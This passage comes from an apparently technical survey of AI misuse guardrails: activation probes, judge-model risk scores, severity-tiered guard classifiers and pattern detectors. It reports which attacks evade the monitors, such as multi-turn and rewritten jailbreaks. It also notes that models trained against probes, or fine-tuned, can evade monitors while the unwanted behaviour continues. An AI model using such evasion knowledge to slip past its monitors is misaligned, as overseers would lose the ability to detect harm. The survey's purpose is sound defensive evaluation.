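The probes showed both failures from the worked example. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and nearly all long ones, while the attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. The MultiMax probes caught almost every long attack, but the version with 20 heads also flagged four out of five harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts largely fixed the attention probe, at 22 times the training cost. The rolling-mean probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts.

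The long attacks suit this probe, however, because each is a short harmful request inside a lot of unrelated code. They don't test how well the probe detects harmful content spread thinly across a long document. The sample also seems small. The team discarded most of its long attacks because they overlapped with training data, and nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/231. If the test had 231 long attacks, the rolling-mean probe missed 7 and prompted Flash missed 14.

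The linear probes may have been at a disadvantage too. On a set of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of about 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear method, had 0.95. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. These settings may also have caused some of the linear probes' errors on cyberattacks, but they would not explain why the mean failed so much more often on long prompts than on short ones.

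According to one of the paper's captions, the probes perform better than language models at over 10,000 times lower cost. The probes cost less because they reuse the model's activations, but whether they are more accurate depends on how much a missed attack counts. With the weights above, prompted Flash and Pro both have a lower test error than any probe in the study. When the team counted a missed attack as 1 instead of 5 and chose new thresholds, the rolling-mean probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The prompted models return only a decision, so they had no threshold to adjust. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so it is safer to describe the probes as comparable to Flash and Pro and better than Flash-Lite, as the paper does elsewhere.

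The probe and the prompted model also fail on different prompts. With the original weights, the rolling-mean probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, and flagged half as many short hard negatives. But it missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, both about twice Flash's rate. The high miss rate on multi-turn attacks is unsurprising, since the training data included only 41 of them.

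Google has since drawn on this work to put probes for cyber misuse into Gemini products. The study covers one kind of misuse and scores only what users send. It does not test whether a probe can flag a response partway through, which requires a meaningful score at every token.

### Training a probe to score while the model writes

Anthropic's researchers designed their probes to give a score after every token, but their labels only marked whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. Many harmful responses begin with a harmless introduction. If every token of such a response is labeled harmful during training, the probe learns to give higher scores to introductions that also appear in harmless responses.

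*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two changes to training. The first replaces each token's logit with the mean of the latest 16, so that one token with an unusually high logit cannot trigger a flag alone. The second gives each position t a weight in the training loss that depends on its smoothed logit, m_t:

weight_t = exp(m_t / τ) / (sum of exp(m_k / τ) over all positions k)

The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are, and the team set it to 1. If three positions have smoothed logits of −3, −1 and +4, the third gets about 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on the first two positions add almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the loss comes from the mistaken +4, which is appropriate because a single flag would stop the response.

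To test these changes, the researchers trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe with neither change let through the most attacks. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results, and much shorter or longer windows performed worse.

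A probe that read all the model's layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer, which they name as a limitation of their study.

The all-layer probe let through fewer attacks than a small external classifier and nearly matched a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, so it could serve in both stages of Anthropic's production system. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the response at any point, even late, so more attacks may have succeeded than the test recorded. The exchanges were also at most 20,000 tokens long, far shorter than Google's long prompts.

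In live use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 logits. The team did not try training with the moving average, so the probe's logits are averaged slightly differently in live use than in training.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. This may be because probes respond partly to vocabulary. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes gave high scores to specialist terms in harmless exchanges, including a discussion of game strategy. Averaging scores over 16 tokens removes isolated spikes, but it does not help when most of those tokens score high, as they can in a chemistry question with technical terms in every sentence.

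### Category scores at every token

Each of the probes above produces a score for one kind of harm. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a larger add-on that reads the activations of an unchanged model and returns a probability for each of 29 risk categories at every position it scores. Each category has its own threshold, which the guardrail can apply while the model is writing.

PGuard typically reads three layers. At each token, it computes a weight for each layer and sums the weighted activations, so different layers can dominate at different points in the text. The simplest version then scores each token separately. Two other versions carry information forward from earlier tokens. One uses moving averages at several speeds, and the other uses a small recurrent network that updates a stored summary after each token. The developers labelled segments of text instead of single tokens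 and trained on positions near the end of each segment, where enough of the text has appeared to judge it.

Carrying information forward improved average F1 on responses. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, average F1 was 79.5% for the simple version, 83.3% with moving averages and 86.0% with the recurrent network. A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored 86.6%. But the simple version did best on prompts about cyberattacks and dangerous materials, with 83.3% against 78.9% for the recurrent network.

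Even on a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduces output speed by only 0.8% to 2.3%. Operators can save computation by scoring only every tenth token, though the two more complex versions still update their stored information at every token.

Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That would let an operator stop most of them early. But this figure alone cannot rule out that PGuard was reacting to the prompt instead of the response, the shortcut that Lenin and colleagues tested for.

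False alarms are a bigger obstacle. PGuard, using the recurrent network on the same 9-billion-parameter model, flagged 7.0% of the WildChat queries that its developers counted as harmless and 16.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which is designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Anthropic set its probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The two WildChat figures are not directly comparable, because PGuard covers many more kinds of harm and the samples may differ. But an operator who wanted a rate near Anthropic's would have to raise PGuard's thresholds and accept lower recall than its F1 scores reflect.

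### Tied to one model

Operators can use a probe only if they can read the guarded model's activations, which, as with logits, means running the model themselves. Customers who use a model through a commercial interface usually receive only text, so they need a guard classifier or a judge model instead.

A probe's weights also work only with the model it was trained on. Another model may use lists of activations of a different length, and even if the length is the same, the numbers will mean something different. PGuard's developers therefore have to choose layers and train again for every new model, even one from the same family. The thresholds also vary by model. In the moving-average version, the threshold for extremist ideology in text queries is 19%, 45%, 50% or 10%, depending on which of four Qwen models PGuard reads.

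An update to the same model is a less clear case. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models from four families and ran them unchanged on two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The AUC stayed similar, although the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. This may be because a probe still pointing in the old direction picks up cos 35°, or about 82%, of the signal. A 5-logit difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt shrinks to about 4.1, which may keep their order the same but move one of them across a fixed threshold.

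A stable AUC is therefore not enough reason to keep an old probe in service. On an independent set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends retesting a probe at its working threshold after every update to the guarded model.

Fine-tuning can do more damage if it rewards the model for a low probe score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models this way to reduce unwanted behaviour, and warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the behaviour continues. It compares fixed probes with probes that are adjusted after each change to the model and probes that are refitted from scratch. Refitting needs labelled examples, but the operator can reuse the old prompts and responses and only has to recompute their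 activations. Refitting does not always restore protection. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites work in which a fine-tuned model could still evade monitors refitted on its ordinary activations.

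## Scores from a judge model and scores that grade severity

Unlike a probe, a judge model needs neither the guarded model's activations nor labelled training examples. The operator only has to describe in plain language what counts as unsafe, and can change the rules by editing that description. The hard part is getting a number that a guardrail can use, because a language model normally answers in words.

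### Four ways to get a number

The operator can have the judge state a probability, such as "87% likely to be unsafe", or pick a grade from a rubric that describes each grade in words. The operator can also run the judge several times and use the share of runs that end in "unsafe" as the score. Another option is to have software read the probability the judge assigns to each possible grade and average the grades, weighted by those probabilities.

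| Method | Resolution | Cost | Repeatability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | A small set of values in practice | One run | Can change between runs if the judge samples its output | Too many items share the top value |
| Rubric grade | One value per grade | One run | Can jump a whole grade in borderline cases | Ties between items that differ |
| Share of "unsafe" verdicts | n + 1 values for n runs | n runs | Improves with n | All runs repeat the same mistake |
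| Weighted mean over grades | Nearly continuous | One run, plus access to token probabilities | High if the judge writes no reasoning first | Hides a split between low and high grades |

Stated probabilities can miss most unsafe items when the operator tolerates few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) prompted QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to classify items from nine safety test sets and state its confidence from 0 to 100. They also computed a score from the probabilities of the answer tokens, as a guard classifier does. With thresholds that flagged at most 1% of safe items, the token score caught 30.6% of unsafe items on average and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. On five of the nine sets, the stated confidence caught none.

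The two scores ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. They differed at the top of the scale, where a strict threshold has to be set. Suppose a judge gives 3% of safe items a stated score of 95 and never goes higher. A threshold of 95 flags 3% of safe items, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so the operator cannot get a false positive rate of 1%. With token probabilities such as 0.991 and 0.998, the operator could set a threshold between them.

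Stronger judge models may do better than QwQ-32B, though the evidence is a vendor's own test on email. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal AI tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. Four frontier language model configurations that had to write out a probability for every option led on a combined measure. One third of that measure was the share of attacks caught at 95% precision.

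Asking a judge model to grade on a finer scale does not necessarily help it distinguish between responses. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges grade pairs of responses for quality. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and in 20% on a scale from 1 to 99. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, these ties fell from 35% to 24%. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range varied with the judge and the dataset, which makes it hard to predict.

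Repeated runs make the score more precise, but only slowly. With five runs, the share of "unsafe" answers can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the judge would answer "unsafe" half the time in the long run, the standard error is 0.22 after five runs and 0.05 after 100. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) still found a benefit from sampling just five quality scores per item. The majority, median and mean of the five all correlated better with human scores than a single score from the judge's most likely output, and the mean correlated best.

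If a judge model answers in one word and its token probabilities are available, running it repeatedly is mostly unnecessary. A single run gives the probability of the "unsafe" token, and the share of "unsafe" answers over many runs converges on that same probability. Repeated runs are more useful when the judge writes its reasoning first, because the reasoning may differ between runs and lead to different verdicts.

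### Averaging over the grades

The best-known early example of the weighted mean is G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text. The judge reads the item and the rubric, and software takes the probability p_k of each grade k from 1 to K:

score = 1·p_1 + 2·p_2 + … + K·p_K

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains what this preserves. Taking only the most likely grade maps many different sets of probabilities to the same score, as in this invented example with five grades of harm:

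| Item | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Most likely grade | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3 | 2.37 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.63 |

Item B is much more likely than item A to be seriously harmful, but only the mean distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues tested how well each score predicted which of two responses people preferred, and the mean was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one benchmark's safety questions, where the judge graded each response separately and without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.5% to 89.7% for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually performed better than a single decoded grade.

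The mean loses information too. An item that is certainly grade 3 gets the same score as one that is equally likely to be grade 1 or grade 5, although a guardrail against serious harm should treat the second as riskier. An operator who has the grade probabilities can add those for grades 4 and 5 to get the likelihood of serious harm, and set a separate threshold on it. Wang and colleagues tried a related correction for quality, lowering a response's score according to how far its possible grades extended below the mean. The gain was slight, from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark. For a risk score, the correction would instead raise the score according to how far the possible grades extended above the mean.

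Developers no longer need to compute such scores from logits themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a service that only handles questions with a limited set of possible answers. It uses GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI claims it is up to ten times faster than the same model through the ordinary interface. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), a developer can ask for the probability that a condition holds, a choice from a list, or a severity score computed from ordered levels and their probabilities. The service costs $0.10 per million input tokens, output is free, and one request can contain up to 400 questions.

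A fast model may still be too inaccurate to block anything automatically. In Abnormal AI's test, most models caught only a small fraction of attacks when 99% of their flags had to be correct. The Decisions API was an exception, catching most of the attacks that the much slower luna-6-max configuration caught.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict tends to be more accurate, but the probability behind the verdict is less useful as a risk score. The same is true of a guard that reasons before giving a label. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% it lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

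To find out why, the team stopped the reasoning after each token and read the probability of "unsafe". For one safe message, it rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. The average over all false positives rose in the same way. When the reasoning is wrong, the model therefore becomes confident in a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning also narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities over quality grades. On a scale converted to 0–1, their standard deviation averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

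A few safe responses with very high risk scores can make a strict threshold useless. On responses from XSTest, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at a threshold of 0.5, while flagging 17.9% of safe ones. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than 1% of safe responses, it caught no unsafe ones, because more than 1% of safe responses scored at least as high as the highest-scoring unsafe response.

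The size of the effect varies. Fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's recall at 1% by 15.7 points with reasoning, to 13.8%, and raised it by 8.2 points without reasoning, to 40.0%. The original model must have had about 29.5% and 31.8%, so most of the gap appeared during fine-tuning. But QwQ-32B's recall also fell with reasoning, from 30.6% to 16.8%, although the team did not fine-tune that model.

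Reasoning can help even at strict thresholds if it prevents enough mistakes. On CovidQA, which tests whether models can detect answers that a source document doesn't support, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of sound answers at the default threshold. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

Averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2%, and on the other datasets of this kind the average roughly matched or beat the better of the two. The team did not report results from averaging for safety classification. For that task, it tried a remedy that took less compute, telling the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, which was still below its recall without reasoning. An operator who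 needs both a score and an explanation can take the score from a direct answer and request the reasoning separately. These results come from open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Judges that read a policy

Some judges, such as OpenAI's reasoning guard gpt-oss-safeguard, are trained to apply whatever written policy the operator supplies. The guard also comes in a version with 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the guard for nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle poorly, risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and cases where a good, explainable label matters more than speed.

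OpenAI evaluated its own models in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest test, the judge received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The F1 scores in the table come from two ordinary moderation test sets.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
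|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A judge can score 46.3% on this test and still get most of its individual decisions right. If there were ten policies and a judge were right 93% of the time on each, independently, it would get all ten right for only 48% of items. The report doesn't give the number of policies, so the error rate per policy is unknown. The extra training added 11.5 points for the small model and 13.8 for the large one on this test, compared with 2.5 to 4.2 points on the single-policy sets.

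The larger model was barely better than the smaller one, and OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform both. Reasoning about every item also takes a lot of compute. The company uses smaller classifiers to select which items its internal Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes lets it finish after the user has received a reply. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

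The model usually outputs a verdict. In Mozilla.ai's guardrail library (documented in *gpt-oss-safeguard*), the policy becomes the system message, and the model reasons before ending its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Because the weights are open, an operator could read the probability of that final word, but the reasoning may already have pushed it close to 0 or 1. Running the model several times would also give a number but take more compute, and a policy that asks for one of several grades would give a coarser number.

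The written reasoning is not a reliable record of how the policy applies. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. The judge also reads text from the people it is judging, who may try to influence the verdict. In a test of whether a user's message could override the system message, the 120-billion-parameter model followed the system message in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%. Both did worse than the models they were built from. OpenAI considers this less important because the test used a chat setting, and end users should not talk to these models directly. But a judge's input is arranged the same way, with the operator's rules in one message and the user's text in another.

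### Why violation and severity come apart

Scores from guard classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels estimate how likely a violation is, because the training loss is lowest when the score equals the share of similar examples that annotators labelled unsafe. Those labels contain no information about how much damage an item would do.

The score may still rise with severity to some extent. Training sets often combine rules of different strictness, and a more severe item breaks more of them. If nine out of ten sets of rules ban explicit threats and only four ban swearing, threats will score higher. But this depends on which rules were combined, so an operator can't count on a higher threshold to let through the mildest items first.

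FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, instead learns from severity scores. A rubric divides the scale from 0 to 100 into five tiers. For user prompts, they are:

| Score | Tier | Typical prompt | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Benign | Harmless or purely abstract | Answer |
| 21–40 | Low | Mild mention or emotional expression, with no plan | Answer |
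| 41–60 | Moderate | Probing question with vague intent | Answer with a warning |
| 61–80 | High | Request for specific steps, with clear intent | Refuse and offer a safe alternative |
| 81–100 | Extreme | Explicit request for a complete harmful guide | Refuse |

Public training sets rarely include severity scores, so the team used a judge model to assign them from the rubric. It first compared three candidate judges with human annotators on 1,000 items. The best, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Pro, agreed with the humans on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, compared with 51.8% and 52.8% for GPT-5. The rank correlation between Doubao's scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, where 1 means the same order. Many of its errors were therefore probably between neighbouring tiers, but these still change a guardrail's decision if the threshold lies between those tiers.

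### Fitting the scores to existing labels

The judge's scores sometimes contradicted the safe or unsafe label that an item already had in its source dataset. Ding and colleagues treated that label as more reliable and rescaled the score r to fit it:

- safe items: new score = 0.4 × r, which gives a range from 0 to 40;
- unsafe items: new score = 40 + 0.6 × r, which gives a range from 40 to 100.

A raw score of 50 becomes 20 if the dataset label is "safe" and 70 if it is "unsafe". Rescaling keeps the order of scores within each label. For Doubao, it increased agreement with the human annotators to 72.1% on prompts and 65.1% on responses.

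The formula also changes scores that didn't contradict their label. An unsafe item with a raw score of 50 is in the moderate tier, which the loosest of the team's three policies allows. Rescaling raises its target score to 70, above the threshold of 60 that the rubric implies for that policy, so a model that learned these targets perfectly would flag an item the policy allows. This may be one reason why a threshold fitted to labelled data worked better than 60 under the loosest policy, with an F1 of 82.4% against 77.0% on responses.

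The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the judge's reasoning, category and rescaled score. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers for each item and training strengthens those with above-average rewards. The reward has two parts. A correct category earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The score earns between −2 and 2 points:

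score reward = 2 − 4 × |predicted − target| / E

E is the largest possible error for that target. If the target is 70, E is 70, so a prediction of 70 earns 2 points, 35 earns 0 and 0 earns −2. If the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right, predictions of 45 and 70 would earn the same number of points whenever both fell on the same side of the threshold.

The team also trained simpler versions to see which parts mattered. The figures below are averages over the three policies.

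| Training method | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe labels only | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Random high or low scores, based only on those labels | 64.6% | 58.5% |
| Rescaled rubric scores, first stage only | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| Both stages, but rewarding only the category | 69.7% | 65.8% |
| Both stages with the full reward | 81.8% | 80.3% |

The version in the second row was trained to output numbers across the scale, but those numbers contained no more information about severity than yes-or-no labels, and it did no better than a yes-or-no classifier. The large improvement came with the rubric scores. The fourth row shows that reinforcement learning can undo some of that improvement if the reward ignores severity.

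### Testing severity scores under three policies

The test set, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses. The strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate one also allows the low tier, and the loose one allows everything below the high tier. The table includes the F1 that a guardrail would get by flagging every item. This F1 falls from the strict policy to the loose one, because the share of unsafe items drops from 50% to 37.5% to 25%.

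| System | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, fitted thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5, given each policy | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Doubao-1.8, given each policy | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
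| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, fitted thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

On prompts, FlexGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard grows from 1 point under the strict policy to 11 under the loose one. The judges that were given each policy in words were also steadier than Qwen3Guard, even though they returned only a verdict. FlexGuard worked fairly well with thresholds taken from the rubric. An operator can use these thresholds before collecting any labelled data.

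For responses, by contrast, almost every system scored higher under the moderate policy than under the strict one, even though a smaller share of items counts as unsafe under the moderate policy. The systems mainly struggled to separate benign responses from low-harm ones, and FlexGuard's severity training gave it only a small lead there.

Some of the systems compared with FlexGuard could have scored higher with different settings. WildGuard, another guard classifier, had an F1 of 77.5% on responses under the moderate policy with its ordinary labels, but only 54.5% with a fitted threshold, the same as flagging everything. Qwen3Guard also did better on responses with its built-in loose mode than with fitted thresholds, averaging 77.8% against 76.6%. FlexGuard's average lead over that mode on responses is 2.5 points. On prompts, its lead over the best alternative, Doubao-1.8, is 4.5 points.

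The comparison also favored FlexGuard, because Ding and colleagues used the same rubric prompts to create its training scores and to draft the labels for FlexBench, whereas the other guards had learned different rules. A language model proposed each FlexBench label and human annotators then checked it, which raised their speed from about 25 to 90 items an hour. The annotators disagreed with about 30% of the proposed labels for prompts and 37% for responses, but seeing a proposed label first may still have influenced them. The data is all in English, and some categories have few examples. Only 38 of the 2,000 responses contain sexual content, and five involve jailbreaks.

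On five public sets of prompts with ordinary yes-or-no labels, FlexGuard's average F1 was 84.0%, the same as Qwen3Guard's in its loose mode. An operator with one fixed policy would therefore gain little by choosing FlexGuard over Qwen3Guard for prompts, and would need extra compute for the reasoning FlexGuard writes before every score. The team ran FlexGuard with random sampling and averaged three runs. A live guardrail that uses a single run could score the same prompt 38 one time and 43 another, which would change its decision at a threshold of 40.

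Scores may not be comparable across categories. The rubric grades the clarity of the intent, the completeness of the requested action, and the scope of the harm. Clear intent makes a violation more likely, so the scale mixes likelihood with severity. A question about where to buy the latest tools for pirating software can score above 80, while a stated intention to hurt another person, with no method named, scores between 41 and 60. A guardrail with a single threshold of 70 would block the first and allow the second. FlexGuard names a category with each score, so an operator who disagrees with that order can set a lower threshold for violence.

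## Pattern detectors and the combination of several signals

A rule that searches text for credit card numbers is a pattern detector, and it needs no training data, activations or rubric. Other pattern detectors include blocklists of words, recognisers for personal data, and flags on tool calls that can't be undone. Operators often run these detectors beside learned scorers. Red Hat's *Configuring the Guardrails Orchestrator service*, for example, lists built-in regular-expression detectors and classifier models as parts of the same service. The guardrail must then combine several signals about one item into a single decision.

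### What a match establishes

The more distinctive a pattern is, the more reliable its matches are. Access tokens at GitHub, the code-hosting company, used to be strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, which look like the hashes common in code. GitHub therefore introduced prefixes such as "ghp_" and expected them to lower the false positive rate of its scans to 0.5%. It also made the last six characters a 32-bit checksum, which a scanner can check by recomputing it from the rest of the token. A random string of letters and digits with the right prefix has about a 1 in 57 billion chance of passing this check.

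Most identifiers have weaker checks. One in ten random digit strings passes the Luhn check used for card numbers, so adding it would remove about 90% of the false alarms caused by random digits. About one in 97 passes the check for international bank account numbers. *Checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins (Luhn for credit cards, MOD-97 for IBANs)*, a developer's proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, reports that rules without these checks block legitimate AI responses.

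Microsoft combines several weak checks to find US bank routing numbers. The number must have nine digits, start with one of 38 permitted two-digit prefixes, and pass a checksum. About 4% of random nine-digit numbers pass all these checks, so the detector also uses a list of keywords, such as "aba number". Some secrets have no distinctive format to check. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* warns that rules for generic secrets such as private keys often produce false positives.

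Even a perfect match only identifies the string, not whether it poses a risk. A correctly formatted GitHub token in a response may be a revoked one from a tutorial. A pattern detector also misses everything outside its pattern, such as a card number that a customer spells out in words.

Flags on tool calls are also only useful if somebody sets them correctly. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and its blog (2026) describes four optional flags that indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. Software can read these flags instantly and without error, but an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. The standard therefore requires clients to treat flags as unreliable unless they come from a trusted server.

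### Overriding the score or adding to it

An operator can let a match override the risk score or add to it. If the match overrides the score, the guardrail blocks the item regardless of the other signals. If it adds to the score, strong evidence of safety can still outweigh the match. Redaction software sold by PDF Tools offers both options for a failed checksum, with a setting that determines whether the software rejects the match or lowers its score.

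Microsoft's *Leveraging context words* shows how a detector can combine a weak pattern with evidence from nearby words. It uses Presidio, a library for finding personal data, to build a detector for US zip codes. Any five-digit number matches the pattern, so the developer gives a match a score of only 0.01. If a word such as "zip" appears nearby, the software adds 0.35, then raises the result from 0.36 to the minimum of 0.4. If it added 0.45 instead, the score would be 0.46. These settings are hand-picked, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of such matches are zip codes.

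Overrides can also allow an action. A client might run a tool without asking the user if a trusted server marks it as read-only. A wrong flag would then let a harmful call through, however suspicious the other signals were. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or sandboxing instead of flags when an operator needs a guarantee, such as that a tool cannot send data out. It describes flags as better suited to being one of several inputs to a policy engine, which can check them against other signals.

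### How much a match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match counts as evidence that an item is unsafe. It is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds before the match by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose 1% of traffic is unsafe, so the odds that an item is unsafe are 1 to 99. A pattern matches 30% of unsafe items and 0.5% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 60. After a match, the odds are 60 to 99, which is a probability of 38%. If the guardrail blocked every match, 62% of its blocks would be mistakes. For 95% of blocks to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 1,900. A pattern that still matched 30% of unsafe items could then match at most 0.016% of safe ones.

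When the pattern doesn't match, the probability that an item is unsafe falls only from 1% to 0.7%. The drop is small because the pattern doesn't match 70% of unsafe items, compared with 99.5% of safe ones, a ratio of 0.70.

Now suppose a classifier also flags the item. It flags 80% of unsafe items and 4% of safe ones, a ratio of 20. If the two signals are independent given the label, a pattern match does not change the chance of a classifier flag among safe items or among unsafe items. The ratios then multiply, the odds become 1,200 to 99, and the probability that the item is unsafe is 92%.

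This assumption often fails because both signals react to the same words. A security engineer who names a piece of malware may trigger both the blocklist and the classifier. The table shows three degrees of overlap for 100,000 items.

| Items | Unsafe | Safe | Probability of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Pattern matches | 300 | 495 | 38% |
| Both signals, independent given the label | 240 | 20 | 92% |
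| Both signals, classifier flags 40% of safe matches | 240 | 198 | 55% |
| Both signals, classifier flags every match | 300 | 495 | 38% |

In the last row, the classifier adds no information beyond the pattern match. The classifier's overall error rates can be the same in all three cases, so they don't reveal the overlap. To measure it, the operator has to test the classifier on items that the pattern has already matched. This takes a lot of labelled data, because a sample of 10,000 safe items would contain only about 50 matches.

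### Putting scores on one scale

Learned scorers return numbers rather than matches, and those numbers may not be comparable. Suppose a guard classifier scores an item 0.90 out of 1 and a judge model scores it 20 out of 100. Their mean is 10.45, which depends almost entirely on the judge's score. Dividing that score by 100 puts both on the same range, but equal scores may still indicate different levels of risk. A classifier might score most safe prompts near 0.02, while a tool that measures similarity to known attacks might score them 0.60 because they share ordinary English phrasing with those attacks. A score of 0.60 from the similarity tool would therefore not suggest an attack.

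In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) combine three signals about a conversation: how far the topic has drifted (from 0 to 2), how much sensitive information has accumulated (from 0 to 1), and how quickly refusals are becoming rarer (no fixed limits). They rescaled all three to between 0 and 1 and took a weighted sum. The sum's AUC was only about 0.60 on one version of their benchmark, so they keep it for explaining scores and use a trained model to detect risky conversations.

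In one part of the benchmark, the information signal could rate harmless conversations as riskier than harmful ones. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised their names more easily than the fictional names in the harmful conversations. Putting signals on the same scale cannot correct a signal that is uninformative or reversed.

An operator can make different scores comparable by checking each against a sample of safe traffic. If only 0.2% of safe items score as high as the current one, the score is unusual whatever scale it uses. If the operator also has labelled unsafe items, they can compute a likelihood ratio for each range of scores. For example, if 12% of unsafe items and 0.6% of safe items score between 0.70 and 0.80, a score in that range has a ratio of 20. Likelihood ratios also let the operator combine a learned score with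 a pattern match.

### Six combination rules

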